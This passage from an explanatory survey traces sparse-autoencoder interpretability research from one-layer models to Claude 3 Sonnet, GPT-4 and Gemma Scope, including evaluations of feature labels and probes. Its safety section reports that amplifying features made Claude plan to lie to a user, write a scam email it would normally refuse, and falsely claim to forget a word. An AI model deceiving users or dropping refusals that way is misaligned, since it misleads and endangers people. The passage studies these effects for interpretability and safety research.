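Bricken and colleagues turned to finding directions in a trained model, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a few active features:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line, the encoder, computes the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets many of these strengths to exactly zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions in the columns of D, each multiplied by its feature's strength. These columns are the dictionary, and there are usually more of them than neurons in the layer. The lists a and b are learned offsets. This is the same kind of matrix factorisation as in ACE and CRAFT, with f in place of the codes.

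The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. It makes the dictionary account for the activations, but it isn't enough to find meaningful directions, because an SAE with as many features as neurons could copy each neuron and have no error. The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making fewer features active, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

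The triangle's three vectors add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) equals the first vector alone, and also 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times each of the others. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty also increases with strength as well as with the number of active features, so the best strength here is 1 − λ/2, slightly below the true value of 1.

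Sparse dictionary learning has roots in neuroscience. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1997 paper in which Olshausen and Field asked whether V1, the first visual area of the cortex, represents what we see with a few active elements from an overcomplete set. In 2021 Olshausen and others applied dictionary learning to a language model. In a 2022 report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition, and Cunningham and colleagues built on that report. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still gives the same basic encoder and decoder.

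Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because an SAE can learn from billions of examples and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access. In the triangle, for instance, a search for the sparsest combination would recover two features at full strength, whereas the toy network recovers each at only half strength.

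### Inside a one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues chose what they considered the simplest language model that nobody understood, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a single layer. That layer had an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a block of 512 ordinary neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

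The researchers trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and the SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. More data seemed to make the features sharper. Some features stopped responding to anything during training, so the researchers regularly reset them to represent examples the SAE was reconstructing badly. They found no single measure that showed whether an SAE was working, so they relied partly on looking at the features.

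"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) focuses on a dictionary with 4,096 features, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature does not respond to the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature responds in exactly those places.

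They also tested whether the model uses the feature. When they removed it from the layer's activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE learns only from the activations, not from the model's output, so this is independent evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the text. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The closest one responds to a mixture of languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it.

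Finally, they trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for a similar feature in it. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. The correlation was 0.72 for a typical feature and 0.46 for a typical neuron. The two models had the same design and training data, so this is a fairly weak test of whether features are universal.

Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic feature partly because a computer can easily recognise the script. To assess typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented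 and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

Automated tests supported the one co-author's judgement, which would be weak evidence alone. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, and a language model used the description to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. In Jermyn's ratings, features matched their descriptions less well when they were weakly active, which could mean that some of the learned directions are slightly wrong.

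As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised classifiers to test saliency maps. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for the others. They concluded that the original features reflected what the model had learned, but they judged this by inspection and reported no ratings.

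They then replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction survived:

Loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with the MLP's activations set to zero. The measure resembles the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, but its baseline is the zeroed layer instead of random guessing. The 4,096 features recovered 79%, and a dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5%. These figures count every feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it, so they don't measure how much of the layer people understand. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more features than the last.

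### Feature splitting

One feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their main example is base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for it, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Two of the three features were easy to interpret, as one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The distinction is useful because the model receives adjacent digits as a single token. After a token with only one digit, the next character can't be another digit, so the digit feature lowers the probability of digits. The third feature made no sense until researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Someone listing concepts in advance would be unlikely to think of this one.

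Features for common words split too. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. The smallest had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which predicted words like "denominator". A larger one had a feature for "the" in machine learning text, which predicted "dataset" and "classifier". Some features in the larger dictionaries combine parts of several features from smaller ones, so the splits don't form a simple tree.

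Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of which lie in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster by one broader feature. If so, the size of the dictionary matters less than one might think, and a small dictionary is a useful summary. But the splitting of features in larger dictionaries is also consistent with the activations having no natural set of units, so that one can always divide them further. Cunningham and colleagues found that as they varied the sparsity penalty, the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed smoothly, and no setting was clearly best. They take this as some evidence, though not proof, that no single decomposition is correct.

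### Pythia and the test on names

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public multi-layer language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Their SAE's decoder matrix was the transpose of its encoder matrix. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

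"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) scored interpretability automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of a feature from text that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In the early layers, dictionary features scored much higher on average than the residual stream's coordinates, random directions and two standard decompositions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the last layer the dictionary had almost no advantage, possibly because the features there are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see.

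The scores were often low in absolute terms. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Dictionaries with fewer features than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a good interpretability score is not evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

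A second experiment tested whether the features affect the model's answers. In one sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues also ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, and copied some feature strengths from that run into the original one:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) dⱼ

Here cⱼ is the strength of feature j in the original run, c̄ⱼ is its strength in the run with Vanessa, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the features they chose to change. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence, averaged over 50 examples of the task. To get equally close, they changed fewer dictionary features than PCA components, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA.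 Sparse features can therefore isolate one behaviour better than PCA components, though this was only one simple task.

They also looked at individual features, including one that responded to apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability of an "s" coming next, as in "let's". Other features responded to the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

The reconstruction was still far from faithful. Substituting it for the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which means the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options instead of 25. In the MLP layers, many features never became active, sometimes leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

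### Differences from earlier concept extraction

ACE and CRAFT usually explain one class at a time. A language-model SAE instead learns a single dictionary for a whole layer from activations on all kinds of text, so "Arabic script" has the same direction wherever it occurs.

Unlike TCAV, an SAE needs no list of concepts in advance, but it produces thousands of features without naming them or ranking them for any particular question. Earlier researchers could name a few dozen concepts themselves, but nobody can do this for 131,072 features, so both teams used language models to name them. Checking the names thoroughly is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using the descriptions to predict 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

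The larger ambition was to account for everything in a layer. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that SAEs would be a step towards "enumerative safety", a guarantee against dangerous behaviour based on a complete list of a model's features. Finding many interpretable features would not be enough for such a guarantee, because the mechanism someone wanted to rule out could be in the part the dictionary missed, such as the 21% of the MLP's contribution missing from Anthropic's main dictionary or the information lost in the reconstruction of Pythia's activations.

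## Dictionaries with millions of features at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2024–2025)

By the end of 2023, researchers had found interpretable features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only in small language models. It was unclear whether the method would work on much larger commercial models, and three companies tested this within a few months of each other. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes hundreds of smaller dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its openly available Gemma 2 models and released for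 free.

| | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Google DeepMind, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
| Place in the model | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Residual stream, MLP and attention in every layer of the two smaller models; residual stream in three layers of the largest |
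| Features | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | Over 30 million in more than 400 dictionaries |
| Training data | Text similar to part of the model's own training data | 40 billion tokens | 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary |
| Activation rule | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Reconstruction | At least 65% of the variance | Prediction loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute | Varies with sparsity; several versions of each dictionary |
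| Released | A browser for the features | Code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a browser for GPT-4's features | All the dictionaries |

The reconstruction figures for Claude and GPT-4 measure different things, so they don't show which dictionary is better. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind papers call learned directions "latents". Lieberum and colleagues use the term to distinguish these directions from any features the model itself may have.

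### TopK and JumpReLU

An SAE's activation rule keeps some of the encoder's outputs and sets the rest to zero. Anthropic kept the rule it used in 2023, ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes the activations of active features too small. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms their dictionaries.

OpenAI's rule, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers and sets all the others to zero. The number of active features is then fixed in advance, so the loss needs no penalty and consists only of the reconstruction error. JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, gives each feature its own threshold θ. Numbers above the threshold stay unchanged and the others become zero. The loss is

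‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. This penalty depends on how many features are active but not on how strong they are, so it doesn't shrink them. The count changes in jumps as a threshold moves, which leaves ordinary training without a usable gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate one.

Suppose a dictionary has four features, k is 2 and every threshold is 0.5. For two tokens, the rules give:

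| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | (1.2, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
| ReLU | (1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | (1.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
| TopK | (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.9, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0) |

In this example, TopK keeps exactly two features per token, so it keeps a weak feature for the first token and drops a fairly strong one for the second. Gao and colleagues say a fixed number is probably not ideal. JumpReLU lets the number vary between tokens.

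Gao and colleagues compared several rules on GPT-2 small and found that TopK gave the best results overall and ReLU was clearly worse. Lieberum and colleagues cite evidence that JumpReLU is slightly better than TopK. Each company favoured its own rule, but they agreed that the L1 penalty was worth replacing.

### Dead features and scaling laws

Enlarging a dictionary is only useful if the added features become active. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features, or about 12 million.

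Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. Two changes prevented most of this. They initialized each feature's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct e = x − x̂, the part of the activations that the live features fail to reconstruct. This loss is ‖e − ê‖², where ê is the reconstruction of e from a few hundred dead features, and it increases training compute by about 10%. Only 7% of features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

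Both companies used scaling laws to plan these expensive training runs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that predicts how the loss falls as a run gets larger. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed compute budget, more features means fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues measured the loss for many combinations and found that the lowest loss for each budget fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same factor. As budgets grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the length and learning rate of the largest run.

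Gao and colleagues also fitted a law for SAEs on GPT-4 that train until they stop improving. For n features, of which k are active at a time, the reconstruction error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 features and 0.30 for 16.8 million. The second term doesn't depend on n, so with 32 active features the error would never fall below about 0.20, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor. One explanation they suggest is that some of the activations are noise, or have a structure that sparse features can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

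These laws predict the training loss, which is only a proxy for how well a dictionary explains the network. For example, a dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but would explain nothing about the network. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to balance reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether they have balanced them well.

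### How much of the model survives reconstruction

The GPT-4 dictionary recovers 98.2% of the prediction loss relative to setting the activations to zero, the measure that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. Gao and colleagues consider this figure misleading. Every later layer reads the residual stream, so setting it to zero ruins the model, and even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

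The OpenAI researchers prefer to measure what the dictionary loses by how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the activations at one point in GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, which is a large loss.

Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that the model's predictions got worse when the residual stream was replaced with its reconstruction than when the output of an MLP or attention block was, although the share of variance lost was similar. Each block adds only a small amount to the stream, so an error that is large relative to one block's output is small relative to the stream. This makes it hard to compare reconstruction figures from different places in a model, including the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for an MLP.

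Gao and colleagues proposed three further measures, which concern the features themselves:

- To see whether a dictionary contains features that one would expect, they assembled 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. For each task they looked for the single feature that solved it best.
- To see whether a feature has a simple explanation, they looked for short patterns of words that predict when it is active.
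- To see whether a feature has a specific effect, they removed it and measured how many of the model's next-word scores changed. For a list of changes v, they calculate (‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)² and divide by the length of the list. If one score in four changes, the result is 1/4, and if all four change equally, it is 1. Features in GPT-2 small scored 10–14%, compared with about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

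All three measures generally improved as dictionaries grew. Allowing more features to be active at once improved the first and third measures but made word patterns worse as explanations, so the best dictionary depends on what someone wants to do with it.

### Automated labelling

With 16 or 34 million features, researchers depend even more on labels written by language models. Usually, one model describes a feature, another predicts the feature's strength from that description, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and Cunningham and colleagues later applied it to Pythia.

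Templeton and colleagues applied this method to 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, using a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, both to write the labels and to predict activations from them. The features scored significantly higher than the neurons. The labels also made searching for features much faster, because a researcher could run a prompt and read the labels of the active features.

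However, a high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" got a high score, although it is too broad. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them after "don't" or "can't". The label predicts all 100 cases in which the feature is active (100% recall), but only 10% of its predictions are right (10% precision). If most of the test passages activate the feature, these wrong predictions barely lower the score. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

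Measuring precision properly requires running a language model over large amounts of text for every feature, so the researchers used a method that needs less computation. It finds the shortest phrase that still activates a feature, then tests which words in the phrase can be replaced by any other word. This method can express only simple patterns. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. When the researchers rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from these patterns alone, the model still predicted text better than is possible using only pairs of adjacent words, which is a modest result.

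*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about such scores, reporting that they fail to separate a model that has learned something from one that has not. Gao and colleagues themselves write that many of the examples that activate GPT-4's features, when sampled at random activation strengths, don't yet fit a single meaning.

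### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in these dictionaries comes from Anthropic's largest one and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this interpretation, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages that activated the feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. Passages that activated it strongly matched well. It also responded more weakly to other bridges and to San Francisco landmarks. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

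Ratings like these show that the concept is usually present when the feature is active. It is harder to show that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because this requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. The Wikipedia sentences are a basic check, and Templeton and colleagues left a proper test to later work.

They tested the feature's influence by steering, which means setting it to a chosen strength at every token and letting the model continue. Cunningham and colleagues had edited Pythia's activations in the same way, except that they copied the strength from another run instead of choosing it. With the bridge feature set to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

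Anthropic let the public try this version the same week. It was online for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. The programmer Simon Willison asked the model to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

The demonstration is good evidence that the label fits the direction, because the researchers chose the label from text about the bridge and then saw the direction's effect in conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, since Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this was necessary because related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. When they set features to around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense,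 such as one token repeated endlessly.

Removing features that are already active avoids this problem, because everything else stays within its normal range. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Few of the important features were among the most active on the prompt, and the Lakers feature ranked only 70th. To find important features quickly, Templeton and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by the derivative of the output along its direction, the same kind of directional derivative that TCAV uses. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

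Some features were broader than their first examples suggested. One that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to other code errors, but not to a misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation, the model produced a false error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the error.

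### Features related to safety

Anthropic hoped that dictionaries would eventually help to detect dangerous behaviour, so Templeton and colleagues looked for features related to it. They found features for deception, secrecy, seeking power, flattery, bias, security flaws in code and biological weapons. Steering with them often had the expected effect. With the secrecy feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a feature for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

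In another test, the user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had, which a language model can't do. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. Researchers studying this behaviour might not have thought to collect examples of inner conflict, which is an argument for finding features without supervision, although the test used only one prompt.

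Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading too much into these features. Claude's training text contains many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it is unsurprising that the model represents them, and having a feature for lying doesn't mean that the model lies. When users asked Claude about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts, being trapped and AI that threatens humanity. These might be harmless, since a model could use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that it is trained not to be dangerous. Templeton and colleagues say they haven't shown that any feature is useful for safety, only that many might be.

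They also note that a feature's effects may differ from what its examples suggest, and that a different dictionary might group the concepts related to dishonesty differently. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but both would matter to anyone who relied on one feature as a warning sign.

### Why large dictionaries miss known concepts

Such an alarm also requires the dictionary to contain the relevant feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. To look for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept's name and took the five most active features. Claude then described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

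They then did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text. Common names almost always had a feature and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For a dictionary with 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have the same chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

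This is probably because SAE training minimizes average error. A feature that is useful once in a billion tokens hardly affects that average, and the SAE has few examples to learn it from. The language model was trained on very similar text, so it is unclear whether the feature's frequency in the language model's training data or in the SAE's is what matters.

The compute needed to train an SAE also grows quickly. If the training data must contain a fixed number of examples of each concept, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and compute, which depends on features times data, grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million to a billion live features would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4 the data needed grew more slowly, as n^0.65 for n features, but they note that this can't continue indefinitely because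 there would eventually be almost no data per feature. Templeton and colleagues think they may be orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. They expect that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But someone who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, and a safety researcher looking for a rare and specific danger could have the same problem.

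### Gemma Scope and open dictionaries

In early 2024, few people outside the large companies could do this kind of research. Training an SAE takes billions of activations from the model, whereas a probe needs only a few labelled examples. The largest dictionaries were also for models that outsiders could not examine. Some researchers had published dictionaries for small models such as GPT-2, but work on newer models usually covered only the residual stream at a single layer.

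Gemma Scope was meant to change this. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of two sizes at three places in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 42 layers. They added to these 408 dictionaries others with up to about a million features at selected layers. In total they released more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting versions with different sparsity, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. The dictionaries have 30 million features in total, but many probably overlap, so the total isn't comparable to a single dictionary of that size.

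Dictionaries for every layer let researchers follow a computation through the model, which they can't do with a single dictionary from a middle layer. Researchers can also compare layers, sizes and levels of sparsity without training any dictionaries themselves.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release combines JumpReLU SAEs with transcoders, similar networks that learn to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Some of the new tools span several layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the SAEs also use Matryoshka training, in which the first part of a dictionary has to work by itself as a smaller dictionary. This should discourage broad features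 from splitting into many narrow ones.

Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use the tools to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and flattery. Other researchers have begun to use them, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces Gemma Scope 2 as background. Researchers can run any test they like on Gemma's dictionaries, but for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 they have only the examples and results that the companies published.

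## Tests of whether dictionary features are the concepts they are taken for

The label on a dictionary feature is a guess based on a sample of the text that activates it. In the 2024 demonstrations, researchers checked some of these guesses one at a time, including the label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. From 2025 onwards, researchers tested features in large numbers, comparing them with concept-finding methods that need less compute, dictionaries from other training runs, random networks and human annotations.

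### Features against simple supervised directions

A feature that represents a concept should detect it in new text and, when amplified, make the model write about it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the labels that the website Neuronpedia lists for Gemma Scope's features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept they assembled 144 training passages, half of which contained it, and about 72 test passages. Some test passages used a related word in a different sense.

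Two of the rival methods are close relatives of the CAV. One is a linear probe trained on the 144 passages, which is how TCAV finds its direction. The other, DiffMean, skips the classifier and subtracts the average activations of the passages without the concept from those of the passages with it:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Some later versions of TCAV do the same. The SAE feature came with a label, so it needed no examples, but Wu and colleagues also tried using the training passages to pick the feature that best separated the two halves.

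For steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points therefore gets 1.5, and an answer with 0 points on any count gets 0. These are the averages over two layers in each model:

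| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries, so most of the gap in detection between them comes from the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. But someone with labelled passages for choosing a feature could instead use them to compute DiffMean, which detected the concepts better. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the best-chosen features, so this detection test doesn't seem very demanding.

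The steering results are less favourable to CAVs. DiffMean did better than the SAE features, but the linear probe did worse than both, probably because the direction that best separates two sets of activations isn't always the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two units, and both units share the same random noise. A classifier will subtract the second unit to cancel the noise, which gives the direction (1, −1). Adding that direction also lowers the second unit, which the concept doesn't change.

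None of the directions came close to a prompt that simply asked for the concept, except ReFT-r1, which was competitive on the smaller model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, since companies train these models to follow instructions. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison with DiffMean, which had no such advantage.

Other replies attribute the gap to the choice of features. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most of it closes if researchers choose features by their influence on the model's output. The inputs that activate a feature, which most labels describe, are a poor guide to how well it steers. This fits the AxBench result that choosing features for better detection did not improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features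 most correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice, and that features similar to a linear probe's direction steer about equally well. In that case, the supervised direction helps identify the useful features.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with ones from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature of Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries to the tag whose posts it was active on, discarded features with little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored almost as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but lower than prompting. However, AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Their result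 therefore shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but not that a user who has a particular concept in mind will find one for it.

### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, reported on a task that matters more in practice. They tried to detect whether a user's request was harmful, even when the user disguised it. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on kinds of prompts absent from the training data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer opportunities to pick up accidental patterns in its training set than one that reads all of a layer's numbers.

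They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources with new disguises. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to write a dangerous question in capital letters. The results were the opposite of what they expected:

- An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and over 0.999 on the new kinds.
- The best single feature could not even fit the training set.
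- About 20 features together fitted the training set and similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on new kinds of prompts. The dictionary had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, though the loss barely showed on familiar prompts.

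Smith and colleagues offer several explanations but could not tell which was right. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simpler concepts, or it may do so but the SAE failed to learn them. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using a small set of features does not protect against the accidental ones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE had helped improve the probe's training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and from this the researchers learned that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before training any probe. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE features had a slight advantage when the researchers used each feature's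 highest activation in the prompt.

The broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found little advantage of this kind across 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. SAE features sometimes did best on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked for a strong baseline.

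After these results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They did not think their own results alone justified this, but they were also concerned that so few studies had found that SAEs beat simpler methods on a realistic task. They suspect that the field has invested too much in SAEs, though they still consider them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind kept producing dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

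### Dictionaries that change from run to run

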